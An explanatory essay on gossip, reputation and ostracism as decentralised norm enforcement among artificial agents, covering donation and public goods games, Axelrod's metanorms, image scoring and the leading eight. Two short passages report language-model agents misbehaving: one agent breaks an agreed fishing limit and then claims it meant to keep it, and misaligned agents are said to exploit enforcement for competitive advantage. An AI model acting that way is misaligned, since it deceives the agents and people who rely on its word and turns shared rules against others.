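# Gossip and Ostracism as Ways of Enforcing Norms in Societies of Artificial Agents

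## What gossip, reputation and ostracism are, and what they are meant to prevent

Gossip, reputation and ostracism are informal ways for members of a group to enforce rules of conduct on one another when no central authority does so. Members tell each other who behaved badly, form opinions from what they hear, and refuse to deal with those they think badly of. Field researchers have observed this among California cattle ranchers and in college rowing teams, where gossip often concerns individuals who fall short of the group's expectations, according to *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021). Since the late 1990s, researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many programs act independently in one environment, have tried to reproduce these mechanisms in software. Some of these programs follow fixed rules. Others are reinforcement-learning agents,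 which learn by trial and error from a reward signal, or language-model agents, whose decisions and messages come from a large language model.

The alternative is a central enforcer. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) argues that central enforcement becomes impractical in large, widely distributed systems, and that it limits agents' autonomy because it usually works by making violations impossible. When agents police each other, an agent can still break a rule, but others may punish it for doing so.

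### The terms, and a cheat among four agents

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, and they disapprove of or penalise breaches of it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod defined norms by degree, so that a norm exists to the extent that individuals usually act in a certain way and others often punish those they see acting differently. A sanction is a response to conduct that a norm covers. It can reward compliance or penalise a breach, but most work on gossip concerns penalties.

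Gossip is a report or judgement about an agent, passed to others who did not see what it did. It can be favourable. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), which builds gossip into language-model agents, counts praise of absent individuals as well as complaints. Reputation is what others believe about an agent's past conduct, which they use to decide how to treat it. Ostracism, or exclusion, means refusing to interact with an agent, or removing it from the group, because of its conduct.

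Suppose four programs, A, B, C and D, lend each other computing time, under a norm that an idle agent lends when asked. D borrows from A, then refuses B while sitting idle. B sends a message to A and C describing the refusal, which neither of them saw. Both now expect D not to lend, so D has a bad reputation. When D next asks A and C for time, both refuse. D avoided making one loan but lost two, and no administrator was involved. This outcome depended on A and C believing B, and they would have treated D the same way if B had invented the refusal.

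Exclusion can be temporary. In *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues discuss a proposal for file-sharing networks in which peers block a member for a fixed period each time it downloads without uploading. The length of the block is hard to choose because a long one keeps out members that a short one would have reformed, while the most stubborn offenders may find even a long block worth accepting.

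### Two games in which self-interest defeats the group

Researchers mostly study these mechanisms in two games. In the donation game, a donor can give up c points to give a recipient a larger benefit b. With c = 1 and b = 3, a donor that gives loses one point and the recipient gains three. If every agent gives once and receives once, each gains two points overall; if all refuse, each gains nothing. But in any single meeting the donor is better off refusing, because refusing saves it a point whatever anyone else does. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), donor and recipient swap roles in the next round but never meet each other again. The recipient therefore can't return the help, and any return has to come from third parties. They can provide it by helping agents that have helped others, which is called indirect reciprocity.

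The public goods game involves the whole group at once. In one version, four agents start with 10 points each and choose how much to put into a common pot, which is then doubled and shared equally. If all contribute everything, the pot grows from 40 to 80 and each agent ends with 20. If one agent keeps its 10 points while the others contribute everything, it also receives a quarter of the 60-point pot, so it ends with 25 and the others with 15. Each point an agent contributes returns only half a point to that agent, so each does best by contributing nothing. If all reason this way, they stay at 10.

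An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent can do better by changing its conduct alone. Universal defection (nobody gives, nobody contributes) is the only equilibrium when agents play either game once, but repetition can create others. If donors help only recipients with no refusal on record, an agent that gives loses 1 now and receives 3 in the next round, while an agent that refuses saves 1 now and receives nothing afterwards. If γ is the weight an agent puts on a payoff one round away relative to a payoff now, giving is worthwhile when 3γ ≥ 1, or in general when γ ≥ c/b.

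Zhu and colleagues prove that under this condition cooperation can be an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game if everyone sees every action, or if only the recipient sees the donor's action but broadcasts a message about it. The result fails if the players know which round is last, because nobody has a reason to give in that round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Universal defection is also an equilibrium of the endless game with gossip, because if every other donor ignores the messages and refuses to give, a lone giver gets nothing in return.

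### Stable patterns that leave a group badly off

A pathological equilibrium is a stable pattern of behavior that no agent gains by leaving on its own, even though it leaves the group worse off than another attainable pattern or harms members who did nothing wrong. The division into three kinds used here is a working one, not an established classification.

One failure that gossip and exclusion are supposed to prevent is general defection, or the exhaustion of a shared resource. Talk does not always prevent it. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a run in which five language-model agents, including an antisocial one named Luke, fished a simulated lake. After Luke took 25 tons in the first month, the group agreed on a limit of 15 tons each. Luke then asked for 25 again, which brought total requests to 71 tons against a stock of 70, and the lake was emptied. The other four had asked for a total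 of 46 tons, so some fish would have survived if Luke had kept to the limit. Another agent challenged Luke only after the harvest, and Luke replied that it had aimed to stay within 15. This is a single run, chosen as an illustration, but it shows how little time there may be for a reputation to form before the damage is final.

A group can also get stuck with a harmful or pointless norm that everyone enforces. For example, agents might refuse to deal with any partner whose messages lack some useless code phrase, and with anyone who deals with such a partner. An agent that dropped the phrase would lose all its partners, so every agent keeps using it, even if the norm harms the agents that enforce it. A milder case may be the "courtesy equilibrium" that *Repage* (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006) describes on eBay, where users gave each other overwhelmingly positive ratings. Sellers with early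 bad ratings left the market, those who stayed rarely received bad ratings, and even a good seller could then have a reason to sell poor goods.

Gossip and ostracism can also lead to the routine exclusion of agents who complied. This can start with a report that accuses an agent of a breach it did not commit, or with guilt by association. In one line of simulations, agents attach reputations to whole groups, so a compliant member of a group with a bad reputation may find no partners. The exclusion lasts if agents who deal with an outcast become outcasts too. Agents can also use enforcement against competitors. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms for competitive advantage, even when nobody had explicitly trained or prompted them to.

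### Axelrod's norms game and the cost of punishing

In 1986, Axelrod used simulations to study why self-interested agents would enforce norms. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) rebuilds his models and describes in full how they work.

In the norms game, 20 agents take turns having an opportunity to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. Each opportunity has a known probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given agent will see the defection. An agent that sees it may punish the defector, who then loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2. An agent's strategy consists of two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each with eight possible levels from 0 to 1. An agent defects when its boldness exceeds the probability of being seen. Its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. After every four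 rounds, agents that scored well above the average leave two offspring, those well below leave none, and the rest leave one, with occasional random mutations.

Axelrod ran this simulation five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes. He still concluded that the population should spend most of its time with high boldness and low vengefulness, which means the norm has collapsed. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. Punishing lowers a vengeful agent's own score, while every agent benefits from the resulting drop in defection. Vengeful agents therefore tend to leave fewer offspring, and once few of them remain, bold agents do better. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone gains when someone punishes offenders, but each prefers that someone else do it.

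Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. In the metanorms game, if an agent sees a defection and does not punish it, any agent that notices may punish that agent. The punished agent loses 9 points and the punisher again loses 2. The norm against defection held in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

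With Axelrod's own parameter values, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but over a million generations it usually collapsed, whatever the starting conditions. When boldness is very low, the few defections that still occur are ones that hardly anyone is likely to see. An agent that sees one and does nothing is just as unlikely to be seen, so it is unlikely to be punished for it, and vengefulness declines. Raising the temptation to defect from 3 to 10 points made the norm last in almost all runs, because regular defections kept vengefulness from declining.

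Galan and Izquierdo also found the payoffs extreme. In one round an agent could gain 3 points from defecting and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When they cut the penalty for not punishing, and the cost of imposing it, to a tenth of their original values, the norm collapsed quickly. The model also relied on the assumption that one trait governed both punishing defectors and punishing non-punishers. Without it, they argue, agents that obeyed the norm but left enforcement to others would gain the advantage, and the problem of getting agents to punish defectors would recur as the problem of getting them to punish non-punishers.

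These results don't rule out metanorms over shorter periods, and nobody can say how many generations of the model correspond to a year in a real system. But they do make punishment that leaves the punisher worse off an unreliable basis for norms. Axelrod listed reputation among the other things that might support a norm. Its advantage in the donation game is that a donor who refuses to help a known defector keeps a point instead of losing two. But onlookers who see only the refusal may take the donor for a defector. Whether they do depends on the assessment rule, which an observer uses to judge an action good or bad and update the actor's reputation. Image scoring, the simplest such rule, counts every refusal against the donor, while the more elaborate "leading eight" rules also consider the recipient's standing.

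### What I believe of you, and what I say others are saying

Punishing openly also exposes the punisher to revenge. Gossip can avoid much of that, for a reason that Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci identified in a book of 2002, which Squazzoni, in *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, reviewed under the book's own title. They separated image from reputation. Image is what I myself believe about you: that you are a cheat, say. Reputation, in their narrower sense of the word, is what I believe people are saying about you. I can accept that you have the reputation of a cheat without believing that you are one. Evolutionary game theorists have generally ignored the distinction and treated reputation as a record of past acts. (Their "image score", despite its name, is a public tally of this sort and not anyone's private opinion.)

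The distinction matters because someone who passes on an image vouches for it, while someone who passes on a reputation vouches only for the existence of the rumour. Sabater and colleagues give this example: "I like that guy, but others say he is a cheater". The speaker names no source, need not believe the charge, and runs less risk of retaliation from the target. Agents can therefore repeat far more than they know at first hand. *Reputation for Complex Societies* (Giardini, Conte and Paolucci, 2017) cites a simulation in which information soon stopped circulating when agents passed on only their own evaluations.

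Sim-Norm is an early model of how sharing information about cheats affects agents that follow a norm. Agents searched a 10-by-10 grid for food, and some obeyed a norm against attacking an agent that was eating its own food. In mixed populations the norm-followers did worse than the cheats because only they held back from attacking. Remembering who had cheated gave them no significant advantage. When they shared this information with neighbours they believed to be norm-followers, they did as well as the cheats, provided the two groups were about equal in size. The agents exchanged evaluations they actually held, so the model supports sharing information but provides little evidence about rumours that nobody vouches for.

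Those rumours are a problem for the theory. A bad reputation can spread through a population even if most members think it undeserved, and a liar's best strategy is to present an invented charge as something others are saying. An agent may even repeat a charge it believes is false, because joining in marks it as one of the group.

### Three views of what gossip and exclusion can do

One view is that gossip and exclusion are enough to keep agents cooperative, because agents shun those they hear have defected, and the prospect of being shunned deters the others from defecting. A second is that they work only with a shared record, honest reporters and stable identities, which simple models tend to assume. A third is that they stabilise bad norms as readily as good ones, because the threat of exclusion gives an agent the same reason to comply whether the norm helps or harms the group.

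## The case that gossip and exclusion can do without a central enforcer

Supporters of this view argue that self-interest can enforce a norm if news of a refusal to help spreads, and if agents who hear it do better by refusing the offender than by helping it. Enforcement is then a by-product of agents deciding whom to deal with, so no agent has to care about the group or have the power to fine or expel others. Economists and evolutionary biologists have worked out when these conditions hold, mostly in the donation game.

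### When a refusal costs more than it saves

Suppose an agent gives in one round and receives in the next, over and over, and that nobody ever again helps an agent that has refused. An agent that always gives pays c now, receives b one round later, pays c again the round after, and so on. With the weight γ on future payoffs, known as the discount factor, this stream is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

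The right-hand side comes from grouping the rounds in pairs. Each pair is worth γb − c when it begins, and counts γ² times as much as the pair before it. An agent that refuses gets nothing in that round. No one will help it again, so it has no reason to give again either, and its total is zero. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing when γb ≥ c, or equivalently γ ≥ c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2. An agent with γ = 0.9 gains about 18.4 points over the whole game by always giving, one with γ = 0.5 gains 2, and one with γ = 0.1 loses half a point, so it should refuse. We can also read γ as the chance that the game continues for another round, in which case a one-in-five chance is enough. Much of the view's appeal comes from how weak this requirement is.

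What matters more is who learns of the refusal. Zhu and colleagues prove that when the recipient alone sees what the donor did and can't tell anyone, universal refusal is the only equilibrium even of the endless game. The recipient will never meet that donor again and so can't retaliate, and nobody else knows there is anything to retaliate for. Once the recipient can broadcast a message, the threshold is c/b, the same as if everyone had watched, so in this model one witness who talks is as good as full publicity. (The language-model agents in their experiments also cooperated far more with gossip than without it.)

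### Image scoring and the chance of being known

Gossip may not reach everyone, as a broadcast does. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out how much agents need to know. In their basic model, each player's image score starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. Each player has a threshold k and helps a recipient only if the recipient's score is at least k. They simulated 100 players with thresholds from −5 (help everyone) to +6 (help no one). Each act of help gave the recipient ten times as many points as the helper lost, and players left offspring in proportion to their points. By generation 166, every surviving player had k = 0, the strictest threshold that still helps a newcomer. Players averaged only 2.5 interactions per generation, so recipients almost never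 returned a favour to the player who had helped them.

For an exact condition they simplified further. A player's score is now good if it helped the last time it was a donor, and bad if it refused. "Discriminators" help partners with a good score, refuse those with a bad one, and give partners they know nothing about the benefit of the doubt. They know any given partner's score with probability q. A refusal saves c, but it costs b if the next potential donor knows about it, so cooperation can be stable only if qb > c, or

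q > c/b

With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators must know the scores of more than one in five of their partners. The average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), where q is the fraction of partners whose scores they know. This threshold is 1.5 rounds when they know every partner's score and 9 rounds when q is 0.25.

If a refusal marks an agent permanently and each later donor knows of it with probability q, the two thresholds combine, and helping is worthwhile when γqb ≥ c. With b = 5c, q must be at least 0.22 for an agent with γ = 0.9 and at least 0.4 for one with γ = 0.5.

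Group size matters because the same number of onlookers is a smaller share of a larger group, which lowers q. When about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Talk can offset this by raising q without anyone having to witness more interactions, and Nowak and Sigmund suggest that human language helped indirect reciprocity in this way.

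Their simulations did not settle into a stable state when mutation was allowed. Where everyone cooperates, players who help indiscriminately do as well as discriminators and can become common by chance. Defectors then exploit them and spread until discriminators return, and the cycle repeats. Even under favourable conditions, the model therefore predicts long periods of cooperation interrupted by breakdowns. Some discrimination is essential. When donors considered only their own score and not the recipient's, fewer than 0.1% of interactions were cooperative.

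### Refusing a cheat looks like cheating

Under image scoring, a discriminator that refuses to help a low scorer lowers its own score, a flaw that Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge. Take b = 5 and c = 1 again, and suppose A, who has a good score, meets D, who refused somebody last time. If A refuses D, it saves 1 point, but a donor who knows of the refusal will then deny A 5 points, so A does better by helping D. But if everyone in A's position helps D, then D loses nothing by its refusals. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, calls this a dilemma, because withholding help harms the refuser's reputation while giving to defectors erodes cooperation.

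Mistakes make it worse. If D accidentally fails to help once, A refuses to help D, the next donor refuses to help A, and one accident starts a chain of refusals among agents who all meant to cooperate. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theoretical work found that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable when agents sometimes fail to give the help they intended.

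Zhu and colleagues' proof for gossip has the same flaw. Their donors help any recipient who has never been labelled "defect" in a message and refuse all others, while recipients truthfully report what the donor did. The proof compares helping with refusing when the recipient has a clean record, but it does not cover a donor with a clean record who meets a known defector. Under the strategy, that donor refuses, the defector truthfully reports "defect", and nobody helps the donor from then on. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, following the strategy is worth 0 to the donor, while helping the defector is worth about 18.4. A self-interested donor would therefore not carry out the threat that is supposed to deter defection.

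When everyone sees every action, the proof avoids the problem with a harsher rule, under which all agents refuse forever after any refusal. One mistake then ends cooperation for everybody. This rule would not work with gossip either, because a recipient who had just been refused would gain by reporting that it had been helped, to keep the rest of the group cooperating.

The proposition holds if the rules are changed slightly so that agents ignore a refusal when the public log already listed the recipient as a defector at the time. A donor that refuses a known defector then saves 1 point and loses nothing, and the condition γ ≥ c/b is unchanged.

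Roberts found another solution, which was to let agents choose whom to help. In his model an agent may donate to anyone in its group or to no one, so it can avoid a defector by helping somebody else, without damaging its own score. In his simulations, image scoring with random pairs produced cycles of cooperation and defection, but with partner choice cooperation was almost maximal. Avoiding defectors in this way is closer to what people usually mean by shunning, although it requires that agents have a choice of partners.

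### The leading eight

Image scoring is a first-order assessment rule because it depends only on what the donor did. A second-order rule also depends on the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's reputation before the act. With two possible reputations and two possible actions, a third-order rule assigns the donor a new reputation in each of eight situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. There are also 16 possible action rules, which determine whether a donor helps, given its own reputation and the recipient's. Together they make 4,096 combinations, or 2,080 if we treat combinations that differ only in which label means "good" as the same.

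Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all of them for combinations that keep cooperation stable, and found eight. According to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021), once a population uses one of these "leading eight", no mutant that follows a different action rule can invade. The eight agree on five judgements and differ on the other three, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. The table lists them alongside image scoring and the two of the eight that don't need the donor's previous reputation, simple standing and stern judging.

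| Donor before | Recipient | Donor's act | Leading eight | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Good | Good | Refuses | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Bad | Good | Refuses | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuses | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Good | Bad | Helps | Free | Good | Good | Bad |
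| Bad | Bad | Helps | Free | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Refuses | Free | Bad | Good | Good |

Image scoring gets only one of the five fixed judgements wrong, that of a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) lists this judgement as the justification of punishment, alongside the maintenance of cooperation, the identification of defectors, and apology and forgiveness. Apology and forgiveness means that a bad donor becomes good again by helping a good recipient.

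Forgiveness and justified punishment together stop a mistake from spreading. Suppose D accidentally refuses B and becomes bad. A refuses D and stays good. D then helps C, who is good, and becomes good again. The group has lost two donations, and nobody has a reason to refuse A. This is why the leading eight reach full cooperation when errors are rare, as *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) reports.

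The three free judgements still affect how strict a group is. Simple standing approves of anything a donor does to a bad recipient, while stern judging condemns anyone who helps a bad recipient. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) points out that stern judging therefore always leaves exactly one action that keeps an agent good.

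Merchants seem to have arrived at justified refusal without any theory. The economic historian Avner Greif described a coalition of Mediterranean traders in the 11th century who agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. If someone cheated a known cheat who later traded on his own account, the coalition did not count it as cheating.

However, the repair requires gossip to carry more information. Image scoring needs only the report "D refused B", but under the leading eight the listener must also know B's reputation at the time. That reputation came from earlier reports about B, which depended on the reputations of B's partners, and so on.

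### A punishment that leaves the punisher better off

In Axelrod's norms game, the norm collapsed because the punisher lost 2 points for punishing while everyone shared the benefit. Punishing someone by withholding help instead saves the punisher the resources that helping would have used. In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004), Panchanathan and Boyd used this to explain how groups could sustain public goods.

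Their model has two stages. First, each member of a group of n decides whether to pay C towards a collective project that produces a benefit B, shared among the other members. Then the group plays a game of mutual aid. In each round one randomly chosen member is in need, and each of the others may give it b at a cost of c to themselves. Another round follows with probability w. Three strategies compete:

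- Defectors neither contribute to the project nor help anyone.
- Cooperators contribute and try to help everyone in need.
- Shunners contribute, but try to help only those in good standing.

Anyone who does not contribute to the project is in bad standing for life. A contributor loses its standing by failing to help someone in good standing, and can regain it by helping later. Cooperators and Shunners sometimes fail to help by mistake, with probability e. When Shunners are common, Defectors can't invade if

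((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − c) × (1 − we) > C

The left side is what a member in good standing can expect to gain from mutual aid over its lifetime. Panchanathan and Boyd use n = 100, b = 2, c = 1, w = 0.95 and e = 0.05 in one of their illustrations, which makes the left side about 17.9. They set C at 5, so a Defector saves 5 points and gives up almost 18.

The more important comparison is between Shunners and Cooperators, who are the natural second-order free riders because they contribute but leave the punishing to others. When a player has fallen into bad standing through a mistake, a Cooperator gives up c to help it, while a Shunner refuses and keeps both c and its reputation. Shunners therefore do better as long as c is positive, mistakes occur and the game continues. In earlier models of costly punishment, mistakes undermined the punishers because somebody had to give up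 part of their payoff to punish the resulting offences. Here, Shunners punish by withholding help, so they keep c each time they do it.

Exclusion rewards the excluder but lowers the group's average payoff, because the group loses b − c each time a member withholds help. The condition does not include the benefit B, so Panchanathan and Boyd note that exclusion can sustain any behaviour that costs less than mutual aid is worth, including projects that cost more than they produce.

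*Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, a comment in *Nature*, questioned whether they had solved the problem, and they published a reply. The model's rules deal with one kind of free rider, an agent that contributes to the project and then takes aid without giving any. It loses its good standing the first time it fails to help a member in good standing. Free riders that leave the work of reporting to others are harder to rule out, because the model includes no reporting and assumes that every member knows every other member's history.

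### How little can agents know?

Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that, in principle, agents can enforce cooperation without records or gossip. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, explains the argument. Agents meet in random pairs, do not recognise their partners, and see only what those partners do to them. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects on it, and from then on defects on everyone. A single defection therefore spreads from partner to partner and eventually comes back to the agent that started it. If agents are patient enough, this prospect deters them from defecting first. The time the defection takes to spread grows only with the logarithm of the population, so the number of agents is not in itself a great obstacle.

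This is consistent with the result of Zhu and colleagues that cooperation is impossible when only the recipient sees the donor's action. Their game is endless and no pair ever meets twice, which requires an unlimited supply of agents. The infection never gets back to the agent who started it in an unlimited population, but it does in a finite one.

Enforcement by contagion is fragile, though. An agent that has just suffered a defection may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread, which would weaken the threat. Glenn Ellison fixed this in 1994 by making the punishment milder, and his version also tolerates mistakes if they are rare enough, but not agents that always defect. Wolitzky reports a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya that if each agent independently has even a small fixed chance of being a committed defector, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous population are close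 to those of universal defection, however patient the other agents are. I think this counts against using contagion for enforcement among software agents, where one faulty program can defect indefinitely.

In a large population, recognising partners is not enough to sustain cooperation. An agent learns about only one other agent at each meeting, so it needs on the order of N meetings to keep track of N agents, and by then punishment is too distant to deter anyone. Gossip removes this limit. If two agents can tell each other what they think of everybody else before they act, the information exchanged at each meeting grows with the size of the population, and Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation is possible again under fairly permissive conditions. In a related result, Kandori's 1992 paper shows that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label,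 such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes with its conduct according to fixed rules. Theory therefore supports enforcement without a central authority in large groups, but mainly when agents have information about one another's conduct.

### Reports that arrive, are believed and are judged alike

In most of these models, no agent gives up any payoff to supply the information. *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, by Santos, Pacheco and Santos, examines what happens when recipients must give up some payoff to report what a donor did. Reporting then becomes a second-order free-rider problem, since everyone benefits from the reports but each agent would rather stay silent. Of the rules examined, which were based on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation, only stern judging and simple standing could still sustain cooperation. Even these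 worked only if reporting involved a small loss and donors could predict fairly accurately whether a recipient would report. Donors treat an agent better when they know it will report, which gives it a reason to accept the loss. On a trading platform, donors could predict who will report from a visible history of past reviews.

Agents must also have reason to believe what they hear. In the equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues construct, a recipient's payoff does not depend on what it says about the donor. The recipient therefore has no incentive either to tell the truth or to lie, and a small bribe or grudge would be enough to make it lie.

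The assumption that agents judge alike is easier to overlook. The leading eight are stable against mutants that act differently, in a population where everyone applies the same assessment rule and agrees about everyone's reputation. Panchanathan and Boyd show what can happen when standards differ. They added Reciprocators, who practise mutual aid but neither contribute to the collective project nor care who does. When a few Shunners arrive in a population of Reciprocators, they regard every Reciprocator as a free rider and refuse to help. The Reciprocators see the newcomers refusing members in good standing, and refuse them in return. The Shunners lose most of the benefits of mutual aid and die out, unless they interact mainly with one another. Each side is enforcing a norm correctly by its own standards, and more rounds of mutual aid make it harder for the Shunners to gain a foothold.

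## The case that word of mouth needs a shared record, honest reporters and stable identities

Shunners and Reciprocators came into conflict because they judged by different standards. Agents that share a standard can also come into conflict if each keeps its own opinions of the others. The theory of the leading eight avoids this by assuming that every reputation is public. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) describes this assumption as a central authority that assigns each donor a new reputation, which the whole population then adopts. So some of the theory behind decentralised enforcement assumes a centralised record.

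Theoretical results support the view that gossip and exclusion fail without such help, though most of the failures also have a known remedy.

### How one misperception spreads

Suppose everyone uses stern judging, a norm under which agents should help the good and refuse the bad. A and B both watch X help somebody, but A mistakes the help for a refusal. A now thinks X is bad, and B thinks X is good.

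Next Y, who shares B's opinion of X, helps X. B approves because it thinks X is good, but A condemns Y because it thinks X is bad. Both saw the act correctly and applied the same rule, yet they now disagree about Y as well as X. When A later meets Y, A refuses to help and thinks the refusal is justified. B thinks Y is good, so when it sees the refusal, it concludes that A is bad.

Bad opinions can spread quickly under stern judging. Suppose agents' opinions are independent and a small fraction δ of them are bad. An observer condemns a donor whenever the two disagree about the recipient, which happens with probability 2δ(1 − δ). This is nearly 2δ while δ is small, so bad opinions almost double each time the agents reassess one another. They stop growing when 2δ(1 − δ) = δ, or δ = 1/2, where reputations carry no information.

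Simple standing never condemns a donor for helping, so only a refusal can spread the disagreement, and bad opinions don't multiply. But they fade slowly. If observers make mistakes in 2% of their assessments, about one opinion in eight ends up bad. (Both results follow from a formula in Murase and Hilbe (2024), *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*.)

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested all of the leading eight under these conditions. It simulated populations of 50 agents with b = 5 and c = 1. Agents had a 90% chance of seeing each interaction they were not involved in, and they misperceived 5% of what they saw. Each of the eight competed with agents that always helped and agents that never did. Agents tended to imitate others who earned more.

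Followers of four of the eight rules, including simple standing and stern judging, made up less than 1% of the population over time, and defectors made up nearly all the rest. Under these four rules, a bad agent is judged good for refusing to help another bad agent, so defectors can regain a good reputation by refusing each other. In a population with equal numbers of defectors, unconditional helpers and followers of one of these rules, the rule-followers considered defectors good between 31% and 50% of the time. Followers of two other rules made up 24% and 30% of the population. Followers of another reached 50%, but they came to consider everyone bad and helped nobody.

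Only "consistent standing" did well, with 89%. It differs from stern judging only when a bad donor meets a bad recipient, in which case the donor should help rather than refuse. Even with this rule, the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%, and some simulations suggested that a variant differing in one judgement could invade. The agents saw almost everything, so cooperation suffered because of small private errors that they never compared, rather than a lack of information.

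### When one agent's opinion says nothing about another's

Murase and Hilbe proved more generally that if opinions are independent, no norm of helping the good and refusing the bad is evolutionarily stable. Agents that behave differently can always enter a population that follows such a norm.

The explanation uses three agents. Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Alice cares about Charlie's opinion of Bob, because Charlie may one day decide whether to help her. But she knows only her own opinion of Bob, which by assumption gives her no information about Charlie's. If she treats agents she thinks are good differently from those she thinks are bad, her choices look random to Charlie, so she gains nothing by doing so.

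Alice's best policy is then either to help everyone or to help no one, depending on how much helping improves her reputation. If agents help those they think good and refuse the rest, a donation costing c brings an expected return of b × P, where

P = h[R(G,C) − R(G,D)] + (1 − h)[R(B,C) − R(B,D)]

Here h is the share of opinions that are good. R(G,C) is the chance that an observer approves of a donor who helps a recipient the observer thinks good, and R(G,D) is the chance that it approves of a donor who refuses to help. R(B,C) and R(B,D) are the corresponding chances when the observer thinks the recipient bad.

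Suppose b = 5, c = 1 and the error rate is 2%. Under simple standing, h is 0.875 and P is 0.84, so giving away 1 point brings back 4.2 on average, and Alice should help everyone. But defectors can exploit a population of agents who help everyone. Under stern judging, h is 0.5 and the two terms cancel, so P is 0. Helping does nothing for Alice's reputation, so she should help no one. If bP exactly equals c, every policy earns the same, and agents who ignore reputations can become common by chance.

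Murase and Hilbe acknowledge that the proof has limits. It covers only populations with at most two strategies. Earlier work suggests that followers of simple standing and unconditional helpers can coexist and keep defectors out, though nobody knows whether this mixture would survive a wider range of rival strategies. Other mechanisms, such as dividing the population into groups, might also support cooperation when opinions are independent.

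Real opinions are seldom fully independent, since agents often witness the same events. Murase and Hilbe measured agreement as the chance that one agent thinks Bob is good given that another does. More agreement made cooperation easier to sustain under both stern judging and simple standing. But agents who watch the same events can still disagree. When every agent saw every act but independently misjudged 2% of them, the chance of agreement was only 0.5 under stern judging, and the norm was unstable at any ratio of benefit to cost. Under simple standing, the chance was about 0.98 and cooperation was stable, but only if the benefit was less than about twice the cost. With larger benefits, helping everyone gave an agent a higher payoff than refusing to help those it thought were bad.

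### How much talk restores agreement

Hilbe and colleagues' agents never discussed what they saw, and the paper suggests that norms which fail under private information might succeed if agents shared it. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) worked out how much gossip those norms would need to succeed.

In their model, every agent plays the donation game with every other. Each agent then judges each donor by one randomly chosen interaction, so two observers may have watched the same donor deal with different recipients. A period of gossip follows, and the cycle repeats until reputations settle. Gossip takes one of two forms:

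- With peer gossip, each agent asks a randomly chosen peer about a given third agent and adopts the peer's opinion. The agents do this for T rounds. In a population of N, the amount of gossip is τ = T/N, and it multiplies the disagreement left by private observation by e^(−τ).
- With a single source, one agent, chosen at random for that period, answers everybody's questions. Each agent consults it about a given third agent with probability Q. Two agents are certain to agree only if both consulted it, which has probability Q², so disagreement is multiplied by 1 − Q².

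The two forms have identical effects on agreement when τ = −log(1 − Q²). They also share a threshold. Under stern judging, a population of agents that help the good and refuse the bad is stable only if τ exceeds

τ* = log{ [2 − x/(x − 1/(2(1 − u)))] × [x/(x − x*)] }

where x is b/c, u is the rate of errors in assessment, and x* is the lowest ratio that would support cooperation if all reputations were public. With 2% errors in both assessment and action, x* is about 1.06. At b/c = 5 the threshold τ* is then about 0.12, which corresponds to consulting a single source about one agent in three. The required amount falls as the benefit of cooperation rises, and grows without limit as b/c approaches x*.

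This result is encouraging for the problem of disagreement, because a modest amount of gossip stabilizes the rule that did worst without it. However, a stable norm may not produce much cooperation. The table shows the share of opinions that are good when everyone follows stern judging, calculated from the model's equations with the same 2% error rates. The cooperation rate is only slightly lower, because agents help those they think are good.

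| Peer gossip (τ) | Chance of consulting a single source (Q) | Share of opinions that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.12 | 33% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 70% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 96% |

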